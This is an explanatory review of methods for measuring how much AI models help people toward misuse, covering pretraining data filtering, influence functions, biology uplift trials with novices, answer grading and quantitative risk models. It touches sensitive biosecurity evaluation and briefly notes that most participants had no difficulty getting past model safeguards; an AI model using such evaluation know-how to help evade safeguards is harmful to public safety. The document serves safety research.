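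The researchers expressed the rise in loss as an equivalent reduction in the computing power used for training. Their largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead of individual tokens, the fraction was about 1/30.

On two of the three multiple-choice medical tests, the models trained without medical tokens did worse than the one trained without medical documents. The scores may understate the difference, because both kinds of model were close to chance on the tests based on medical entrance and licensing exams, and a model that is already guessing can't score much lower even if it knows less. The smaller models were too weak, even without filtering, for the tests to show whether filtering had any effect, though their losses on medical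 text already differed clearly.

One of Rathi and Radford's methods lets the model read medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. Loss measures how well the model predicts tokens, so it might overstate how much ability the model has lost. Partly for this reason, they also asked the largest models common health questions and had another language model grade the replies. Removing tokens made the replies about 10 times less correct according to the text of the paper, and up to 20 times according to a figure caption. Removing documents had a smaller effect on the grades, as it did on the loss. Some of the filtered models' replies used medical words fluently but were completely wrong, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

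*Deep Ignorance* filtered out biology closer to real misuse, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. A milder version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the second stage and removed 4.96% in that stage.

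The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on the WMDP biology questions, with no apparent loss of general knowledge. The drop was clearest on a version of the test that scores each of the four answers separately instead of showing them to the model together. A question counts as right if the model's perplexity, corrected for length, is lowest on the correct answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. It uses the same quantity as held-out loss but measures it only on the words of the answer, so thousands of irrelevant words can't dilute the result.

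However, the researchers took the filter's blocklist terms from 24,453 documents that accompany the WMDP test, so the filter was well suited to removing what this test asks about. They also added biology documents with deliberate errors to try to suppress the knowledge further. This often raised the filtered models' scores, but a change in scores isn't always a change in knowledge. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions.

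Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models, one with and one without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. Removing the documents lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Because the unfiltered model knew so little, the experiment is weak evidence of what the same documents would contribute to a stronger model.

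Chen and colleagues' results also show that a classifier's accuracy on test examples may not predict how well it filters real training data. A large model following written instructions was best at recognizing harmful documents in a set of artificial examples. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's score on the harmful questions. They suggest that the artificial examples may have differed too much from real documents.

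Some methods do more than remove data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppresses medical knowledge while a model trains on filtered text. The resulting model may predict medical text worse than one that never saw any, so comparing it with an unfiltered model could overstate what the medical text contributed.

### Genomes and proteins

Biological models learn from sequences such as DNA rather than from text. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs to predict the next base. DNA has four bases, so a model that assigns them equal probability has a loss of 2 bits per base and a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means the model has learned patterns in the sequence.

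Evo 2's developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers checked the effect using several measures, including the model's perplexity on the excluded kinds of virus and its ability to predict the effects of mutations. The commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion weakened both the modelling of sequences and later predictions about human viruses.

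Evo 2's high perplexity on the excluded viruses is to be expected if the filter worked, but it doesn't show how much difference the filter made, because some viral sequences may be hard to predict even for a model that has seen many similar ones. Measuring that difference would require comparing Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the viruses as well.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison for proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. The models learn by filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence. The researchers measured each model's loss on held-out proteins and tested whether it could rank mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements. They also tested whether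 its internal calculations could be used to predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

| Measure on viral proteins | Model sizes at which filtering caused a clear decline |
|---|---|
| Loss on held-out sequences | All five |
| Predicting contacts within a protein | 150 million parameters and above |
| Ranking the effects of mutations | 650 million and 3 billion |

At the two smallest sizes, the loss showed an effect that neither ability test clearly showed. This could mean that a model has to predict sequences fairly well before its predictions are useful for anything else. The difference could also come from the amount of data, since the researchers had 5,161 viral sequences for measuring loss and only 31 sets of mutation measurements. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

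The effect of filtering grew with model size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, rank correlation with the mutation measurements (where 1 is perfect agreement) rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. Rathi and Radford also found this pattern. An experiment on a small model may therefore underestimate what the same data would contribute to a large one.

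A dataset's size was a poor predictor of its contribution. In the 650-million-parameter models, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the training entries and raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.15 bits. The broadest removed about 42 times as many entries but raised the loss by about 0.23 bits. The rise also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among the families with enough test sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers were confident that mutation predictions had worsened.

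On other proteins, Maiwald and colleagues treated any change in loss below 0.02 nats (about 0.029 bits) as equivalent to no change. That margin is sensible for checking that a filter has done no general damage, but it is nearly 60 times the rise in loss in the door-code example, so a rise that small would be counted as no change.

None of these measures directly shows whether a model could help someone do harm. Wei and colleagues treat perplexity, mutation effects and virulence (how severe an infection is) as separate tests, because a model may do well on one and badly on another. Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet converts a change in loss or correlation into biological risk for models like theirs.

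Perplexity may also mainly indicate how unusual a sequence is. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) examined ESM3-open, a protein model trained without viral sequences. Its internal representations still separated viral proteins from cellular ones, and the main direction of variation among proteins tracked their perplexity. A model can thus assign viral proteins high perplexity and still represent them in a way that makes them easy to recognize. The researchers suggest that such representations could help screen for viruses.

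### Estimating a document's contribution without retraining

Retraining once for every document is impossible when there are hundreds of millions of them. Influence functions are a cheaper alternative. They estimate how the loss on a test example z′ would change if a training example z had slightly more weight. As *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt* (2024) gives the formula, following Koh and Liang,

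I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the loss on z responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model's parameters. The more sharply it curves in a given direction, the less z can move the parameters in that direction. The formula first estimates how far z would move the parameters, then how much that movement would change the loss on z′.

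Suppose a model has one parameter, its guess at the width of a door, and its loss is half the squared error. Its 100 training doors have an average width of 90 cm, so it guesses 90. One is a double door, 190 cm wide. The gradient for the double door is 90 − 190 = −100, the gradient for a new door of 80 cm is 90 − 80 = 10, and the Hessian is 1. The influence is −10 × 1 × (−100) = 1,000. Removing one example in 100 changes its weight by −1/100, so the formula predicts that the loss on the new door will fall by 10. Retraining without the double door gives a guess of 88.99 cm, and the loss falls by 9.6.

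The formula is much harder to use with language models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a simple bowl-shaped curve. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024) points out that a language model's loss doesn't have this shape, which makes calculations with the Hessian unstable. The paper's method therefore leaves the Hessian out.

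Researchers can check such estimates against real retraining with the linear datamodeling score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a version that uses 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data. The researchers predict each model's loss on a test passage by adding up the influence estimates of the examples it was trained on. The score measures how closely the ranking of the models by predicted loss matches their ranking by actual loss. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

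The scores can be very low. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tested its method on a language model with only 14 million parameters, and the best score was 0.11 after a wide search for good settings. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found poor performance across several tasks, and suggested that earlier successes came from favourable case studies more than from accurate calculation.

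An estimate that ranks random halves of a dataset badly can still help find the most important material. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces a software library for this kind of analysis, scored individual training tokens by their effect on a model's answers to WMDP biology questions. Removing tokens according to these scores raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random. This is better evidence for the developer's purpose, though it comes from one model and one test.

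A high score doesn't show why a document matters. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that the document may share a feature with the test question that is unrelated to the answer, such as its language. If someone asks in Spanish for a door code, the highest-scoring document might be a Spanish recipe. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant and distracting text both make the estimates less accurate.

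Chen and colleagues tried a simpler method that compares how well two models predict the same document, one an ordinary model and the other trained on harmful text. If the second model has a much lower perplexity, the document probably resembles the harmful text. This method needs no gradients, but it measures resemblance rather than contribution. It would flag a document that repeats what a thousand others contain, and could miss an innocent-looking one that supplies a missing step.

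### Data that matter in combination

Removing one dataset at a time has the same problem as separately scoring the two slips of paper that only together reveal the lock code. If a model needs both of two datasets, each appears to contribute everything, and if they duplicate each other, each appears to contribute nothing. To find out how datasets work together, the developer has to remove them in combination. Twenty datasets have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and each needs its own training run.

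Imperfect filters create a similar uncertainty. If a filtered model does almost as well as an unfiltered one, the removed data may have been unimportant, or enough of the same material may have got past the filter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short French passages in English documents. When they deliberately added errors to their filter's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective.

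The comparison also applies only to the models as they were at the end of the experiment. Maiwald et al. and Wei et al. found that later training can restore at least some of the abilities that filtering removed.

A filtered model may be able to use the missing information without more training if that information is in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models on 1,000 questions that another language model had written from summaries of biology papers, with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, as they might if they could search the web. The researchers note that a user with the same search tool could find the information without the model, so the model's uplift would probably be limited. But a novice might still need the model to explain the summary, and neither the loss on held-out text nor a test without the summary would measure that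 help.

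## Testing people with and without AI help

In an uplift trial, evaluators give a chatbot to some novices, withhold it from others, and set both groups the same task. This is the most direct way to find out whether the chatbot helps them. Evaluators don't have to guess what each participant believes or how well they can use a piece of text, because the results reflect real people's beliefs and abilities. But a trial costs far more than counting bits, and it can only use tasks that are safe to set.

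### People alone, AI alone and people with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions:

1. People do the task without AI, using search engines and other ordinary tools.
2. The AI model does the task by itself.
3. People do the task with the model's help.

Comparing the first and third conditions gives the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone

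A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. The second condition shows whether the people contributed anything. The synergy ratio, S, uses the better of the two solo performances as the denominator. Suppose 10% of burglars can open a certain door, 40% can do so with a chatbot, and a robot that the chatbot controls succeeds 50% of the time. Then U is 4, because the chatbot quadruples the burglars' success rate, and S is 0.8, because the robot succeeds more often than burglars using the chatbot.

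Vaccaro and colleagues value the ratio because it has no unit, so researchers can compare tasks scored by accuracy, speed or quality. But the ratio depends on where the scale starts. If graders score plans from 0 to 4, an improvement from 1 to 4 gives U = 4. If they number the same five grades 1 to 5, the same improvement is from 2 to 5 and gives U = 2.5.

Success rates have a true zero, but they can't exceed 100%. If 55% of people succeed alone, U can't exceed about 1.8, even if everyone succeeds with AI. A fivefold uplift is possible only when at most 20% succeed alone.

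If nobody succeeds alone, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag" and want it to trigger the highest scrutiny, because the model has made an incapable person capable. But a trial can record no successes even when the true rate is above zero. If 76 burglars each make one random guess at the ten-switch lock, there is a 93% chance that all fail. If one member of a second group then guesses correctly while using a worthless chatbot, U is infinite. The flag therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many people succeeded in each group.

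Small trials can also miss real uplift. A trial's statistical power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, giving U ≥ 5 as an example. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether the uplift lies within preset limits before claiming that the model is safe.

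*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes the opposite view. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that pursuing statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They would rather record in detail how AI changes what people do, because they think regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. These records can show why a model helps or fails to help. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how large the uplift is, and detailed records of a few volunteers can't provide that estimate.

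### The uplift ratio in bits

When U is a ratio of success rates, its base-2 logarithm is a number of bits. A model that doubles the success rate provides 1 bit, one that multiplies it by 32 provides 5 bits, and one that halves it provides −1 bit.

This is the same formula as min-entropy leakage, with real people in place of the ideal attacker. The five-switch hint is worth 5 bits to an ideal burglar with one try. If half of a group of real burglars misread it and fail, the group's success rate rises 16-fold instead of 32-fold, and log₂ U is 4 bits. The burglars lost the other bit by misreading the hint, and analyzing the text alone could not have revealed that loss.

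Bits are also convenient when a project has several independent steps, because the bits for each step can be added. If a model multiplies the chance of success by 2 at one step (1 bit) and by 4 at another (2 bits), it multiplies the chance of completing both by 8 (3 bits).

Otherwise, taking the logarithm of the ratio adds nothing. Like the other measures that depend only on a ratio of probabilities, the logarithm doesn't show whether success is common or rare. The evaluator also can't calculate it by counting anything in the model's output, because both success rates come from the trial.

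### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks that call for similar abilities. People may get more or less help from AI on the proxy than they would on the dangerous task.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking this by describing each task with numbers for features such as complexity, required expertise and materials. Researchers would use these numbers to calculate how similar two tasks are, then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other. In a hypothetical example, Vaccaro and colleagues give two tasks a similarity of 0.78 and calculate an 88% chance that one is a valid proxy for the other.

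That figure comes from parameters they assumed for illustration. With the same parameters, even a proxy with a similarity of zero has a 68% chance of being valid, so the example illustrates the procedure but can't support any actual proxy. Their standard for validity also varies. In the main text, they say a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variance in performance on similar tasks, but in the appendix they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, or about 6% of the variance.

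A more basic difficulty is that the check requires measuring uplift on the target task, which the researchers wanted to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating proxies on other harmless tasks first. This would help, but a proxy that predicts uplift well on harmless tasks may still predict it poorly on a dangerous one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

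Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models. The participants then received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

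The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. U was therefore 0.79, or −0.34 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, U would have been 1.18.

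The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. A survey of experts and successful forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

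But with a fivefold uplift, about a third of the AI group would have finished, and the trial would almost certainly have detected that. The trial therefore meets the standard in Vaccaro and colleagues' example. It is good evidence that these models did not give these novices a fivefold uplift, but weak evidence against a twofold one.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). In bits, that's about 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4). Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

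The same statistical model estimates that AI multiplied success on the core sequence of tasks by 1.32, an uplift of 0.4 bits. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply success on the whole sequence by about 2.9, or 1.5 bits. Bits from separate tasks don't simply add up here because the tasks differ in how much AI helps, and one person's skill affects all of them.

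The AI group made better progress on individual steps. In growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

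With more time, the people who had reached later steps might have been more likely to finish. They might also have got stuck at the same final obstacles as everyone else, in which case counting completed steps overstates the uplift.

Unlike a real actor, the trial's participants didn't have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. But Hong and colleagues warn that more proficient users, or models with better tools, might achieve more, and they advise against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

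### Keeping the comparison clean

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, lists ways a trial can go wrong. Search engines increasingly include AI answers, so a group given only internet access may still receive AI help. Participants may use a chatbot at home or share what they have learned with someone in the other group. Payment and other incentives can also dramatically affect how well people do.

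All but the last of these problems tend to hide uplift by making the groups more alike. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on the laboratory's network and on participants' devices. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

The participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for comparing the two groups' results. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

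Time is another difficulty. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to a member of the research team writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is relatively cheap. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between.

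Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to fill those gaps, which is to predict U from a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. A measure of leakage or usable information could serve as one of the scores, and trials would then show whether it predicts U. But the paper's review of earlier trials contains only nine values of U, from several different tasks, which is far too few to estimate many weights reliably.

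### Trials on paper and on computers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger uplift on tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six biology and general-knowledge tests, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one longer task each, some with AI and some without. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

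The paper's claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate uses an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the odds ratio is the larger of the two whenever AI helps. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which gives a U of about 3.4, or 1.8 bits.

Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it on a test of virology troubleshooting, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices worked under different conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that AI turned novices into experts. AI alone often did better than novices using it. Models alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices who could consult them scored 25.3%. Without testing AI alone, researchers would have missed this gap and could have underestimated how well a user could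 score by simply copying the model's answers.

On one of the eight tests, the novices did slightly worse with AI (53.4%) than without it (58.2%). The researchers had given both groups the main scientific paper for this task, and suspect that this removed most of the need for AI. If they're right, one well-chosen document was enough to eliminate the uplift. However, they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

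The table compares these two studies with earlier trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list. "Written plans" are plans for a biological attack or for obtaining a biological weapon. Graders scored these plans, but nobody carried them out.

| Trial | Participants | Task | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 0.79 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Questions and computer tasks | about 3.4 |
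| Early trial with teams | 15 teams | Written plans | 0.94 |
| OpenAI | 100 | Research questions | 1.15 |
| Anthropic, first trial | not given | Written plans | 2.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Anthropic, second trial | not given | Written plans | 2.5 (Opus 4), 1.7 (Sonnet 4), 1.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Anthropic, third trial | not given | Virus reconstruction | 1.97 (Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.32 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

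The same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 2.1 in one trial of written plans and 1.5 in another, and only the first result was statistically significant. Without the sample sizes, readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. Comparisons within a trial are more informative because the task and grading are the same, and in each trial that tested several models, the newer and larger ones gave more uplift.

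The trials also measured different things. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their result concerns what the models can do. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

In bits, these ratios range from about −0.3 to 1.8. Some participants in the laboratory trial exchanged more than a million tokens with the models, but the estimated uplift on a typical task was half a bit. Most of what a model writes is explanation, repetition or error, and only a little of it changes whether someone succeeds.

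### Skill that is hard to write down

Novices without AI had similarly low success rates in both main studies (5% and 6.6%), so their starting point can't explain why AI helped so much more with computer tasks. One possible reason is that laboratory work needs practical skill that a text can't supply. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people have but can't fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins used the idea to explain why scientists struggled to build a new kind of laser from published papers alone, and Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later applied it to the design of nuclear weapons.

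Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of moving a small amount of liquid with a pipette. Written instructions may say to do it gently, but how gently depends on the liquid, the equipment and the room, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Her other example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists. The cult sprayed what it believed to be anthrax over part of Tokyo but harmed nobody, which Olvera attributes to a lack of experience with the particular steps involved.

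If she is right, a burglar could have a perfect lock-picking manual and still be unable to feel when a pin has moved. Every measure of the manual's information would then overestimate its uplift.

A commenter on Olvera's essay who has worked with DNA calls her account a slight exaggeration. In the commenter's experience, ordinary coordination and first-year college chemistry are enough for most of the work, and Aum Shinrikyo was unusually incompetent. Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience provides little security because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

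The laboratory trial gives each side some support. More than half of the internet group succeeded in growing cells with no human help, although experts had expected this to be difficult for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few completed the whole sequence.

Some of those failures came from using the wrong components or method, not from poor manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. One task required participants to choose the right components and method before starting laboratory work. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. But many had asked for several sets, only one of which was right, and then used a wrong one. In their last attempts, only 29 people used both the right components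 and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

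These counts give a rough estimate of how much better advice and better execution could each add. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12, a gain of about 1 bit from advice alone. Going from 25 successes to 60 would add another 1.3 bits, which would require more practical skill or help during the laboratory work. The 1-bit estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized a good plan may also have been better at carrying it out.

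Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and handle badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore show more uplift, but only if the people who now get the right plan can also carry it out.

Models may also be able to supply some of what people call tacit knowledge. SecureBio designed the virology test in Zhang and colleagues' study to probe hands-on experience, and OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered details in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can.

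Some unwritten knowledge, then, is merely scattered, and a model can collect it and put it into words. A measure of usable information could in principle capture this help. Other unwritten knowledge is physical skill, which is hard to convey in words. The participants' preference for YouTube suggests that people can learn at least part of it by watching someone do the work.

### Grading answers

Having experts or another AI model grade the answers is cheaper than running a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that Google asked specialists to judge how accurately its models answered 50 adversarial questions. Specialists can recognize a wrong answer that would fool a novice, but they judge only the text, not what a novice would do with it or could have found elsewhere.

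Automatic grading lets researchers score many more answers, but its accuracy depends on the method. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (ICLR 2026), Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues checked two methods against the judgement of human experts. Counting the correct keywords in an answer agreed with the experts' labels 75% of the time, while having a language model compare the answer with reference answers of known quality agreed 88% of the time.

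Comparison with a good answer probably did better because it can reveal errors that a keyword count misses. For example, an answer could mention every switch on a lock, give the wrong position for half of them, and still get full marks on a keyword count. If the experts were choosing between two labels, random guesses would match theirs half the time, so 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

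Even the better method could badly distort an uplift ratio. Suppose 5% of the plans that people write alone would work, and 20% of the plans they write with AI, so the true U is 4. If a grader mislabels 12% of good plans and 12% of bad ones, it will approve 15.8% of the first group's plans and 27.2% of the second's, and U will appear to be only 1.7. If both error rates are 25%, U will appear to be 1.3. Most plans in both groups are bad, so mistaken approvals add a similar amount to both approval rates and pull their ratio toward 1.

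Other errors can exaggerate uplift. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. A grader who rewarded length would score these answers higher even if they were no more correct. An evaluator could guard against this by having graders score some answers already known to be right or wrong, including long wrong ones.

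The laboratory trial mostly avoided these problems because instruments measured whether participants succeeded. Nobody can safely check a written attack plan this way, so trials of such plans depend on graders' judgement.

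## Risk models and official thresholds

An uplift trial measures how much more often people succeed at a task with AI help. To estimate the extra harm, an evaluator also needs to know how many people would attempt the harmful version, how often they would try and how much damage each success would do. A chatbot that doubles burglars' success rate does far more harm in a town with 1,000 burglars than in a town with one.

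Risk models combine the probabilities of separate events into an estimate of overall risk. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear engineers broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability and calculated the chance of the whole accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) warns that this approach depends on listing in advance how a system can fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI than for a reactor.

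### Six steps from a benchmark to an estimate of harm

In December 2025, SaferAI, a research organization, proposed a method for modeling AI risks quantitatively. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

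1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. The researchers' example lists allow 560 combinations, and they modelled nine.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. These are the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of every parameter when attackers get no real help from AI.
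4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks.
5. Map the indicators to the parameters. Experts imagine that a certain task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate each parameter for attackers who have that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws random values from the range that each expert considers plausible, multiplies them and repeats this many times to get a distribution of annual damage.

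For one scenario, the calculation is

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

An uplift trial could supply only the change in the probability of success. Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks because trials are expensive and their results soon go out of date. They acknowledged that controlled trials would measure uplift more directly, but nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers or with an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

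In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than at the baseline. None of the four parameters was the main cause across all the scenarios. The increase in seven scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference.

### Dividing the uplift among its causes

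Suppose burglars in a town make 100 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time. Each successful burglary costs $2,000, including a smashed door, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Then a chatbot starts giving out door codes. Burglars now make 200 attempts a year and succeed 40% of the time, but they no longer smash doors, so each successful burglary costs $1,000. The expected loss is now $80,000 a year.

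The amount of the $60,000 increase attributed to the additional attempts depends on the order in which the factors change. Doubling the attempts first adds $20,000, while doubling them after the success rate has quadrupled adds $80,000. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. Across the six possible orders of the three factors, that average is $35,000 for the additional attempts.

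Murray and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the logarithm of the harm instead. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log₂(a × b × c) = log₂ a + log₂ b + log₂ c

Doubling the attempts therefore adds 1 to the logarithm whether it happens first or last. Every order gives the same answer, and a factor's Shapley value is simply

φ = log₂ (value with AI / baseline value)

| Factor | Baseline | With the chatbot | Shapley value in dollars | Shapley value in bits | Share |
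|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 200 | +35,000 | +1 | 25% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | +65,000 | +2 | 50% |
| Loss per burglary | $2,000 | $1,000 | −40,000 | −1 | −25% |
| Expected annual loss | $20,000 | $80,000 | +60,000 | +2 | |

The last column follows the cyber study, which divides each value by the sum of the absolute values (here 4 bits). These shares don't depend on the base of the logarithm, but they don't show the size of the uplift. Three factors that changed by 1%, 2% and −1% would have almost the same shares as those in the table.

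With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit, and one bit means expected harm doubles. Like the logarithm of a trial's uplift ratio, this number can't be calculated from the chatbot's replies alone. It also depends on how many burglars there are and what they do with the codes.

As in the previous section, bits add across the necessary steps of an attack, so small gains can build up. Suppose an attack has ten steps and AI raises the chance of success at each, given success at the earlier steps, from 80% to 90%. Each step gains only 0.17 bits, but the whole attack gains 1.7 bits, and its chance of success rises from 11% to 35%.

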